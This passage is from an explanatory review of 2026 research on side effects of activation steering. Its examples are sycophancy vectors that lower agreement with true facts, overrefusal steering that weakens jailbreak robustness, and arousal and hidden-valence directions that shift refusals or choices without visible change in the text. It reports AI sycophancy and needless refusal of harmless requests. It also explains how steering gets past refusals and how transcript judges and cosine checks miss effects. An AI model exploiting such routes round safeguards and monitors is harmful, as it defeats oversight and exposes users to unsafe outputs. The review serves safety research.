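An evaluator who used only stance A would miss the damage to the model's answers on hard facts, which shows only in stance B, where the correct answer is to agree. In stance A, agreement on matters of taste collapses, as intended, and the model rejects the flat Earth both before and after steering. Its agreement with the false stance starts at 0.9%, so it has almost no room to fall. Because of this floor effect, the false stance can't reveal a general push towards "no". A vector that made the model answer "no" to everything would get a perfect score on this test.

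The targeted behavior can also be near its floor before steering. Buchan repeated part of the experiment at α = 1 with a neutral prompt and with one that casts the model as an expert. Without steering, sycophantic agreement was 5% with the neutral prompt and 2% with the expert one, compared with 93% with the casual prompt, so there was little for steering to reduce. Steering still did harm, lowering agreement with three true facts from 100% to 70% with the neutral prompt and to 93% with the expert one, compared with 97% with the casual prompt. Each figure is based on about 30 replies, but the neutral result is troubling because many people ask a model questions that plainly.

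### Predicting which topics will move

Buchan also tried to predict how strongly steering would affect a topic, using the lower of the model's baseline agreement rates with the two sides. This measure is 75% for summer against winter, where the rates are 100% and 75%, and 0% for the shape of the Earth. Across the 25 topics, it correlated at 0.88 with the size of the steering effect. Buchan then wrote 12 new topics, predicted their effects from the original 25, and got a correlation of 0.84. The clearest miss was on whether zoos are ethical. The model agreed with both sides (73% and 87%), so the predicted effect was 72%, but the actual effect was 24%.

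The replication is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to the original topics. But part of the correlation may be arithmetic. If a model already rejects one side of a topic, steering can lower agreement only on the other side, so agreement has less room to fall on topics with a low minimum. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found a similar relationship using only false claims. Across 30 configurations, the fall in sycophancy correlated with its starting level at 0.75. The comparison between opinions and true facts is more informative than either correlation because their baselines are close.

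### Two subspaces and one vector

If the model represents deference and factual agreement differently, a vector might be able to change one without the other. Buchan took the activations behind 149 "yes" answers on sycophantic topics and 54 on true facts, and found the ten directions along which each group varies most. The similarity of two such sets of k directions is

G = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ

where the θᵢ are the angles between the spaces they span. G is 1 if the spaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It came to 0.153, compared with an average of 0.317 when Buchan split the same answers into two groups at random.

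The two kinds of agreement thus occupy largely different subspaces, but the steering vector overlaps about equally with both. The sycophantic subspace contains 31% of the vector's squared length and the factual subspace contains 33%. As with speaking rate, steering can't necessarily change an attribute just because it can be read from the activations.

The random split is a weak control for the first finding because it mixes answers about pets and planets in both groups, while the real split separates them. Some of the difference may therefore come from subject matter. Comparing one set of sycophantic topics with another would show how much subject matter contributes.

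Buchan finds the equal overlap puzzling, given how unequal the effects were, and suggests two explanations. The push may have different consequences as the model generates the reply, or the distinction may exist in individual attention heads and get lost when the residual stream adds their outputs. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) offers some support for working with individual heads. In Gemma-3, the heads most closely linked to sycophancy attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, where the user disagrees, and steering them reduced sycophantic replies.

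There may be a simpler explanation, which is that the model was surer of the facts. Agreement rates near 100% say little about how strongly a model favours "yes". The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), show the difference better. In this invented example, steering lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 5 for both statements:

| Invented figures | "Yes" before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
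| Tea is better than coffee | 95% | 2.9 | −2.1 | 11% |
| The Earth is round | 99.9% | 6.9 | 1.9 | 87% |

In 20 samples, the first statement would typically get 19 yeses and the second 20, so their baselines would look alike. Yet the same push produces falls much like those Buchan measured. Disagreement could therefore still be uniform if "uniform" refers to the size of the push, and we would then expect the equal overlap. Buchan comes close to this point when noting that the predictor may track how shallow the model's agreement is.

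It would also account for the result with the neutral prompt. The casual prompt makes "yes" more likely on everything, so agreement with facts has more margin before it starts to fall. Measuring the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", instead of counting sampled answers, would test this explanation.

### What a yes or a no leaves out

Some of the true statements contain a "not", which makes the answers ambiguous. Someone asked "Vaccines do not cause autism. Do you agree?" might reply "No, they don't", and Buchan's program would count that as disagreement. Without steering, the model accepted the four hard facts with positive wording 95% to 100% of the time. It accepted the vaccine statement 83% of the time and the dinosaur statement 55%, though it never agreed with the false version of either. Some of that apparent disagreement is probably due to the wording, and a vector that favours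 the word "no" would increase it without making the model less accurate.

In a check of 100 of the program's readings, a second language model's readings matched 95 or 96, but the check left out replies that opened with YES or NO, where this problem would arise. Wording can't explain everything, because the three facts that fell to 70% under the neutral prompt (the shape of the Earth, climate change and the moon landing) are all worded positively.

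Having to answer before explaining may matter too. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had only 96 tokens to reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%, and overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

Lee also steered the same model, Qwen3-4B, when it answered without reasoning. A vector meant to stop the model caving in cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Buchan found the same kind of side effect in a different model and task. It is unknown whether steering would be as imprecise if Qwen3-4B could reason before answering.

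Buchan's evidence on facts comes from six statements and one small model, whose 4-bit weights may alter its activations. Mistral-7B-Instruct was sycophantic on similar topics, but the same procedure lowered its sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, which is too small a drop for a useful test of specificity.

### Better contrast pairs

The way the vector is built makes this result likely. Buchan's "agree" group contains agreement with true facts as well as with opinions, so steering away from that group reduces both. The groups also aren't matched pairs. The activations come from before the reply, so they depend on the prompt and not on which answer the model samples. The vector therefore mainly separates prompts that tend to get a "yes" from prompts that tend to get a "no", and the second kind includes prompts about the flat Earth and the faked moon landing.

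A cleaner vector would need examples of agreeing and disagreeing with both true and false claims. One could then subtract one difference from another:

v = (agree with false − disagree with false) − (agree with true − disagree with true)

Anything that only distinguishes "yes" from "no" appears in both brackets and cancels, leaving whatever is specific to agreeing with a falsehood, if the model represents that.

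*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses part of this design. In each of its pairs, the user states a fact correctly in one example and incorrectly in the other, and the assistant gives exactly the same reply to both, such as "Yes, that's right." Because the replies are identical, the difference between the examples can reflect whether the claim is true, but not the word "yes." This suits the probes the pairs were made for, but a steering vector made from the same pairs might change whether the model treats a claim as true rather than whether it agrees with the user.

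The most direct evidence comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, which built separate vectors for agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. In Qwen3-30B, the two vectors were almost identical in early layers (a cosine of 0.99) and nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Buchan's model, showed the same pattern. Layer 8 may therefore be too early to separate the two, although Buchan's mixed vector was also non-specific at layer 16.

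In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the vector for false claims changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 7.1 points across layers. It changed no other behaviour by more than 0.55 points on average. But the main tests raised sycophancy from nearly zero, while the model already agreed with every true claim. A general push towards "yes" would have given the same result, because correct agreement could not rise any further, a ceiling effect that is the reverse of Buchan's floor effect.

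In a further test on TruthfulQA questions, steering did lower sycophancy, from 49.8% to 45.3%, while correct agreement went from 6.2% to 6.0%. Correct agreement started near zero this time, so it had little room to fall. But in log-odds, which allow for the different starting points, sycophantic agreement still fell about five times as much. This suggests that the steering was selective, though it reduced sycophancy very little.

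Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, got a larger reduction using pairs about opinions in which the answers were letters rather than "yes" and "no". Their vector lowered Qwen 3 32B's sycophancy rate on philosophical questions by 20.9 points, from about 84%. On eight true and eight false claims, the steered model still gave the right fact in all 16 free-text replies. This is encouraging, but the replies were graded by an AI reviewer that knew which condition each came from. It gave credit for any reply that contained the right fact, even if the reply also misleadingly agreed with a false premise. Sixteen claims are also too few to rule out a fall as large as the one Buchan found.

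Separating opinions from facts may also help. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, built one vector for giving in on facts and another for giving in on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two had a cosine of −0.11. Applying them with separate strengths reduced sycophancy to 9% on facts and 7% on opinions, compared with 11% and 14% for a single combined vector. In Gemma-3-12B the cosine was 0.84, so there was less to separate. They did not test agreement with true claims, which the steering could also have reduced.

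Better pairs may not be enough if a model handles deference and justified changes of mind in much the same way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that measures to reduce sycophancy, including steering in the open models, also made models less likely to accept a claim from a reliable source. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the leading commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

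Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried to separate yielding to pressure from responding to evidence in four open models. They used one vector for the effect of a user who merely insists and another for the effect of a note containing evidence. The cosine similarity between the two was typically about 0.6. Both vectors measure a change from the model's state before any second message, so some of the overlap may come simply from receiving a message. Ma and colleagues then removed each vector's component along the other. After this change, steering improved the response to evidence without making the model yield more to pressure in 10 of 36 settings, up from 5. The count rose from zero to three in Llama-3.2-3B but fell from two to one in Llama-3.1-8B.

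## Fewer needless refusals and resistance to misuse

Overrefusal means turning down harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Goyal and Daumé give the example of someone who wants to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play. A model that answers is more useful, but steering it to refuse less could also make it help people who mean harm. Steering against sycophancy has the opposite risk, since it can make a model say "no" too readily.

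Goyal and Daumé tested for this with plain harmful requests and with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests designed to get past a model's refusals. Steered models mostly did well on the plain requests but badly on the jailbreaks.

### General, control and robust specificity

General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated skills. Goyal and Daumé tested skills with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They measured fluency with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

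Control specificity is about the behaviour closest to the target, which here is refusing requests that really are harmful. Robust specificity is about whether that behaviour survives a change in the inputs, such as a jailbreak. The safety score for both is 1 minus the harmfulness that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, assigns to the replies. For the robust test, Goyal and Daumé combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known jailbreaks to make 2,500 cases.

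Efficacy is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answers. A reply counts as an answer if it contains no refusal phrase such as "I am sorry", so an evasive or garbled reply would count too.

### Five methods and two training sets

The experiment covered four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and five ways of finding a vector. Four of these were taking the difference of means, using the weights of a probe, training the vector to make the wanted replies more probable, and ReFT-r1, which combined that training with a probe. These four methods add the vector at one layer and one token position.

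The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, starts with two differences of means. The vector w_f separates suspicious-looking requests from plainly harmless ones, and w_t separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The method subtracts some or all of the overlap, much as Shen and colleagues did with style and truth. With w_t scaled to length 1, this gives

w = w_f − λ (w_t · w_f) w_t

where λ sets how much of the overlap to subtract. Instead of adding w, the method removes each activation's component along it.

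For the other four methods, the positive examples were harmless and suspicious-looking requests with helpful replies, and the negative examples were suspicious-looking requests with refusals. In a second version, Goyal and Daumé added harmful requests with refusals to the positive group, so that the vector would also favour correct refusals. They used 256 examples for training and another 100 to choose the layer, position and strength.

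### Llama 8B with a difference of means

These are the full results for one model and method, from the version trained with harmful requests:

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-looking requests answered | 0.84 | 0.92 | +0.08 | +10% |
| Same, harder set from another source | 0.43 | 0.58 | +0.15 | +35% |
| MMLU | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.07 | −13% |
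| GSM8K | 0.45 | 0.50 | +0.05 | +11% |
| Perplexity | 3.84 | 3.88 | +0.04 | +1% |
| Safety, plain harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.93 | −0.04 | −4% |
| Safety, jailbreaks | 0.55 | 0.27 | −0.28 | −51% |

The unsteered model was already weak against jailbreaks, and the five steering methods reduced its robustness by 35% to 55%, or 0.19 to 0.30 in absolute terms. Goyal and Daumé give absolute changes in their tables but mostly relative ones in their text.

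Relative changes also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. The gain of 0.08 is 10% of the baseline, but it halves needless refusals, from 16% to 8%. The loss of 0.04 on plain harmful requests is not statistically significant, but if it is real, the rate of unsafe replies more than doubles, from 3% to 7%.

How much these changes matter depends on who uses the model. Suppose a service receives 1,000 suspicious-looking but harmless requests for every 10 jailbreaks. At these rates, steering would produce 80 more answers to harmless requests and about three more unsafe replies. That trade might be good if the unsafe replies are merely rude, but very bad if they help someone build a weapon.

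### How much the plain test can show

Steering may seem to leave refusals of plain harmful requests unaffected partly because the model refuses them so firmly. A similar margin may have protected true facts in Buchan's sycophancy test, and log-odds again allow a rough check. In Llama 8B, safety on jailbreaks fell by 1.2 in log-odds. The same drop would take safety on plain requests from 97% to 91%, close to the 93% that Goyal and Daumé measured. The table repeats this calculation for difference-of-means steering in all four models.

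| Model | Suspicious-looking requests answered | Safety, jailbreaks | Safety, plain requests | Plain safety expected from an equal push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.27 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.86 |

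In the two Llama models, a uniform push towards compliance explains nearly all of the results. Steering pushed these models towards complying with plain harmful requests as well as disguised ones, but they started further from complying with the plain ones. Qwen and Gemma refused plain harmful requests more often than a uniform push would predict, and Gemma refused them more often than it did before steering. In these two models, steering seems to affect plain and disguised harmful requests differently.

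Adding harmful requests to the training examples made little difference. Without them, the difference of means in Llama 8B gained 0.09 on suspicious-looking requests, lost 0.03 on plain harmful ones and lost 0.28 on jailbreaks. One likely reason is that Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength by maximising compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones. If they did so in both versions, the version without harmful training examples also had some protection for refusals of plain harmful requests. Another is that additive steering pushes every request by the same amount. Extra training examples can change the direction of that push but can't make it depend on whether the request is harmful.

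No method was best everywhere. In Llama 8B, partial orthogonalisation raised compliance on the harder set of harmless requests from 0.43 to 1.00, far more than the difference of means did, and lost slightly less on jailbreaks (0.25). The probe vector lost the most on jailbreaks (0.30) and also lost a significant 0.10 on plain requests.

The trained vector in Qwen 7B seems safer than the rest, perhaps because it damaged the model so badly that its replies were too poor to be harmful. It gained 0.05 on plain harmful requests and lost only 0.05 on jailbreaks, but the model's MMLU score fell from 0.62 to 0.33, not far above guessing, and its perplexity rose from about 4 to 16. The same method without harmful training examples left MMLU almost intact and lost 0.22 on jailbreaks.

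### Where jailbreaks lie among the activations

To explain the loss of robustness, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations of Qwen 7B at layer 20, at the last token of each request, along their two main components. Harmful requests with a jailbreak were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests were. The steering vectors push activations towards the region where the model complies. Requests with a jailbreak start near the edge of that region, so a small push can be enough to move them into it, while plain harmful requests start far away and usually stay outside.

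This account fits the results for the Llama models well, but it rests on a two-dimensional picture of a space with thousands of dimensions. Similar pictures for the other models have the same limitation. Goyal and Daumé don't report whether the jailbreaks nearest the edge were the ones that began to succeed, which would be a more direct test. They say that including jailbreaks when tuning the vector might help, but doubt that this would protect against new kinds of attack.

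Steering vectors unrelated to refusal can cause the same problem. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found that steering models towards JSON, a harmless output format, also weakened their refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) trains a direction to subtract from a steering vector, to try to keep the model safe while preserving the vector's usefulness. Subtracting the refusal direction itself does not fully restore safety, even though a vector's cosine similarity to that direction is a warning sign.

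### Supplied context and distracting context

Goyal and Daumé repeated the experiment with a different target, faithfulness to a text supplied with the question. Language models sometimes ignore such a text when it contradicts what they learned in training. In one artificial test item, the question is who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship. The correct answer is Arkansas, but the supplied text names Duke, so a faithful model should answer "Duke". Faithfulness is useful in practice because the supplied text is often more recent than the model's training data.

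Steering should preserve the model's ability to answer correctly from memory when it is given no text. In the robust test, the supplied text is related but irrelevant, for example a sentence saying that Kentucky won in 1996. The model should ignore it and answer "Arkansas". The table shows the share of correct answers before and after steering with a difference of means.

| Model | Text contradicts memory | No text | Distracting text | Relative loss with distracting text |
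|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 | 46% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 | 84% |
| Llama 3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 | 82% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 | 93% |

Gemma has the smallest absolute loss with distracting text, 0.13, but that is nearly all it had to lose.

A safety margin can't explain these results. Llama 8B answered about half the questions correctly both without a text and with a distracting one, but steering lowered only the score with the distracting text. The difference between control and robust specificity is therefore clearer here than with refusals.

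The loss is less clearly a side effect in the strict sense. The vector was trained to make the model favour the supplied text, and none of the training examples contained irrelevant text. When the steered model relies on the sentence about Kentucky, this may be the behaviour the vector was trained to produce, in a case where it is unwanted. The examples meant to protect existing behaviour had no supplied text, so they couldn't train the steered model to distinguish relevant from irrelevant text.

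The scoring also doesn't show why an answer was wrong. An answer must match the correct one exactly, so "Kentucky" and "the text does not say" are both marked wrong. Counting how often the model repeated the distracting name would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from following the text.

### Distress, arousal and refusal

An emotional message can also cause needless refusals. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing distress before ordinary requests, which they left unchanged. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.73% to 22.92% in Qwen3-8B and from 18.23% to 21.35% in Llama 3.1 8B. They count any reply without a substantive answer as a refusal, including one that only comforts the user. This is stricter than looking for refusal phrases.

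Steering against the shift that distress causes lowered Qwen's rate to 18.75%, and compliance with harmful requests fell from 0.52% to zero. But in a separate test on requests without the added distress, steering harder towards compliance raised harmful compliance. The harmful requests here were plain ones, with or without a distressed opening, and Goyal and Daumé's results suggest that a low compliance rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

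Emotion directions can change refusals even when nobody mentions a feeling. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derived two directions from the activations for 27 emotions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). In Llama 3.1 8B, the unsteered model refused 86.5% of a set of harmful requests. Steering towards higher arousal at a strength of 0.30 lowered this to 59.5%, and steering towards lower arousal raised it to 93.5%. Arousal also affected sycophancy on questions about politics, where agreement with the user's stated view rose from 78% to 84% with higher arousal and fell to 61% with lower arousal. Nine random directions had hardly any effect on either behaviour.

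On a separate set of neutral prompts, arousal steering made the text more intense, by up to 0.50 points on a five-point scale, but barely changed how positive or negative it was. A sentiment score would therefore not show the effect.

The effect on refusal may have more to do with vocabulary than with emotion. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie towards the unpleasant and calm ends of the two directions, so higher arousal makes them less likely. Sun and colleagues held the model's scores for 21 words typical of refusing or complying at their values from the start of the reply. Without any steering, this cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while doing the same with 21 random words changed nothing. They don't claim this is the only mechanism.

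### A different choice after the same text

A stricter experiment kept every visible word the same. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a vector from short passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration. With steering off, they had a model write about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had it reread the transcript, steering it only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

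A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them when it produces later tokens. Steering during the second reading changes those stored results but not the transcript. In OLMo-2-32B, the more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone, and negative steering made the model disfavour it. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoors and outdoors, also had smaller effects than the vector for pleasant and unpleasant states. This is a harder comparison because these vectors carry meaning, and some moved the choice the same way whether Berg and Kaiser added or subtracted them. When they asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed, as expected if the model had come to associate the zone with something good or bad.

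The effect was clear in five of the seven models. It was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B, and Gemma tended to disfavor any steered zone at high strengths. Steering did not much reduce most models' ability to repeat the passages word for word, so garbled memory of the text probably did not cause the change in preference.

The tone stayed the same because the transcript was fixed by design, so this is not a finding about emotion steering. When Berg and Kaiser steered OLMo while it was writing, the passages became noticeably gloomier or more cheerful, and those words also influenced the choice. But the fixed-transcript result shows that a judge could read everything a model has written, correctly find no change in tone, and still miss an effect on what the model does next. Because the choices were between meaningless labels, it is still unknown whether a hidden trace of this kind could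 also change a refusal.

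## Side effects across 67 behaviours

The experiments so far each checked only a few off-target attributes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, steered towards each in turn, and scored all the others. The behaviours range from humour and analogies to writing tests for code, asking before taking an irreversible action, and refusing risky requests.

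### One entry in the matrix

They worked with three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each steering vector is a difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts. The strength α is a fraction of an activation's typical length, so α = 0.04 adds a vector 4% as long as a typical activation. For each vector, they looked for the widest range of strengths at which the output stayed coherent. The widest range was ±0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and ±0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. This difference is one reason they compare the sizes of effects only within a model.

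A behaviour can change only in contexts where it might appear, and empathy, for example, is unlikely in a reply about a sorting function. The test therefore uses six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each of the 96 prompts, the model wrote four replies at each of five strengths. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, then rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. This gave about 128,000 replies and more than eight million ratings per model. Each score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so if 2 and 3 are equally likely, the score is 2.5.

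The results fill a cross-effect matrix, with a row for every steered behaviour and a column for every scored one. To compute an entry, the researchers fit a straight line to the scores for each prompt and average the slopes. In an invented example, a vector for thoroughness has a range of −0.04 to 0.04, and we want its effect on the use of examples. On one prompt, the average scores are:

| Strength α | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
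|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for using examples | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The slope of the best-fitting line is

Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)² = 0.034 / 0.004 = 8.5

where s is the score and ᾱ is the average strength, here 0. If two more prompts have slopes of 4 and −0.5, the average of the three is 4, and that is the matrix entry. Multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.08, gives 0.32. Going from one end of the range to the other thus raises the score by about a third of a point on average, though on the third prompt the effect went slightly the other way.

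An average slope of 4 could also arise by chance if the slopes vary a lot between prompts. Ong and colleagues therefore divide each average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the slopes divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 96 prompts and a standard deviation of 12, the standard error is 1.2, so an average of 4 is 3.3 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce an average that far from zero less than once in 500 tests.

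Each model has over 3,000 entries, so the usual 5% threshold could let through more than 150 false effects. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the effects that pass should be false, and counted the rest as zero. The smallest change they could typically detect was about 0.1 points. When they rebuilt the matrices from separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and the largest effects almost always kept their sign.

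### Elaboration against terseness

Not every vector worked. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 reliably changed their own behaviour, and the results below come from those. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs are coupled, meaning that steering one behaviour significantly changed the other. That is 22 to 33 side effects for a typical vector. Most are modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few in Gemma-3-4B are large:

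| Steered towards | Scored behaviour | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Resolving the user's problem | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Making code secure | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for novices | +0.89 |

Initiative here means volunteering suggestions and next steps that the user did not ask for. A vector for secure code raises it by almost a full point, which fits a pattern that many of the side effects share. In all three models, this single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. If it explained everything, each row would be the same list of changes multiplied by one number, which would be large for some vectors and small or negative for others. The list runs from initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end to short, punchy answers at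 the other, so vectors with unrelated names have much the same effect, making the model elaborate more or less. This is consistent with Cho and colleagues' finding that concise answers seem less expert. Subtracting the pattern, however, leaves between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects mostly intact.

Such a pattern could come from the judge alone if its scoring instructions overlap, as those for thoroughness and complete follow-up advice might. The pattern would then also appear in ordinary text, but when the judge scored unsteered replies on the same 67 behaviours, the main pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. In a small check with one random seed, steering in a random direction changed the scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

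Reply length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Ong and colleagues predicted each side effect from how much the vector lengthens replies and how strongly the scored behaviour normally correlates with length, which explained only 11% to 19% of the variance. Correcting every score for the judge's usual response to length did not weaken the main pattern. But how strongly a vector follows that pattern correlates at 0.93 to 0.94 with how much it changes length. The researchers conclude that steering changes how much the model elaborates, and that the judge isn't just rewarding long replies.

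That seems right, but it also makes the count of side effects less alarming, because a longer answer has room for an example and a suggested next step, whatever made it longer. As with tone, the best baseline would be a prompted answer, here one of the same length, but the experiment doesn't include one. If the prompted answer contained as many examples as the steered one, the vector for clear policies would have one main side effect, length, and many of the others would follow from it.

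A smaller experiment found a similar pattern without a judge. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Yap ran Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B through 50 scenarios and counted how often it asked the user for help, searched the web, ran code or worked with files. Each effect below is the difference from the unsteered model, divided by the spread.

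| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 |
| Taking risks | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 |

All five vectors made the model more autonomous, and none had its largest effect on the trait it targeted. The vectors have little in common. For example, the tool-use and risk vectors, which act at the same layer, have a cosine similarity of −0.065.

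The measures overstate the similarity somewhat. Yap counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, so a model that does nothing also counts as autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors mainly suppressed tool calls without replacing them with other actions. The deference vector's wrong sign may have a similar cause. Yap scores deference by whether the model asks the user for help, but the contrast pairs were about following instructions literally and not challenging the user, neither of which requires asking questions.

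### Cosine similarity and refusal

Comparing vectors is a doubtful way to predict side effects if vectors at nearly right angles can have the same effect. It is still a common check because a cosine is quick to compute. In the matrices of Ong and colleagues, the cosine between two steering vectors explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several refinements reached 23%, but the best refinement differs between models, and finding it requires measuring the side effects first.

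Cosines predict side effects poorly partly because side effects aren't symmetric. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% have opposite signs, and retesting confirmed nearly all of these. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes its caveats, while an answer that dwells on uncertainty covers less of the topic. A cosine is the same in both directions, so it must get the sign of one effect wrong in each opposite-sign pair. These errors make up only 9% to 13% of the effects in pairs significant in both directions, so most of the cosine's failure must have other causes.

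The usual safety check is the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction, which is the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. If this check worked, vectors that point along the refusal direction would make the model refuse more. Ong and colleagues found correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 between the cosine and the measured change in refusal. None differs clearly from zero, and the 95% intervals rule out anything above 0.19.

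Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, got nearly the opposite result. In five of their six models, the more a vector pointed along the refusal direction, the more it reduced the success of a simple jailbreak, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B, so differences between model families can't fully explain the conflicting results.

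However, the measures differ. Li and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks, whereas the matrix records how strictly the model refuses, averaged over six sets of prompts, only one of which is designed to contain risky requests. A vector that changed refusal by 0.6 points on that set and not at all on the others would have an entry of 0.1, about the smallest effect the matrix can detect. The test by Li and colleagues measures jailbreaks more directly, though their figures imply that it covered only about nine vectors per model.

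Even in those five models, the effect on jailbreaks shrank by only about 15% to 25% when Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their steering vectors. By contrast, subtracting the direction trained in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) brought the average success rate of attacks back to about the unsteered level or below. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't show that a vector is safe.

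Results for one model family may not hold for another. In the two Gemma models, safety behaviours mostly have little involvement in the pattern of elaboration and terseness. Detecting harmful intent, for instance, is less involved in it than about 85% of the scored behaviours. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strictness of refusals is more involved than 79% of the behaviours, and withholding dangerous details is more involved than 84%. A vector that makes answers longer is therefore more likely to disturb refusals in Qwen than in Gemma. Finding that a style vector leaves refusals unchanged in Gemma is weak evidence that it will do the same in Qwen.

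### Forecasting which way a behaviour will move

Measuring one new row of the matrix takes about 1,900 steered replies, each with 67 ratings. Ong and colleagues tried to predict the row from unsteered text alone. They first train a probe for every behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. They then fit a linear map W that predicts the activation at this later layer from the activation at the layer where steering takes place, four or five layers earlier. The forecast for steering behaviour i and scoring behaviour j is

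⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

where vᵢ is the steering vector and rⱼ holds the weights of the probe. W carries the push forward through the network, and the inner product shows whether the push, once it arrives, raises or lowers the probe's estimate.

Leaving out the map can reverse the sign of the forecast, as in this invented two-dimensional example. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and the probe for humour has weights (0.2, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.2, which suggests more humour. But if the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.5, −1), the forecast is 0.5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.5, so the model should become less funny. The forecast for behaviour B when steering A can also differ from the forecast for A when steering B, because the steered behaviour is represented by a vector and the scored one by a probe.

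The researchers tested this on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back, and only on those that the probes recognise reliably. Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right for 68%, 78% and 71% in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The paper describes this as much better than simple baselines, but its appendix shows that the plain cosine got the sign right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the tenth that it predicted to be largest. The difference isn't statistically significant in any model.

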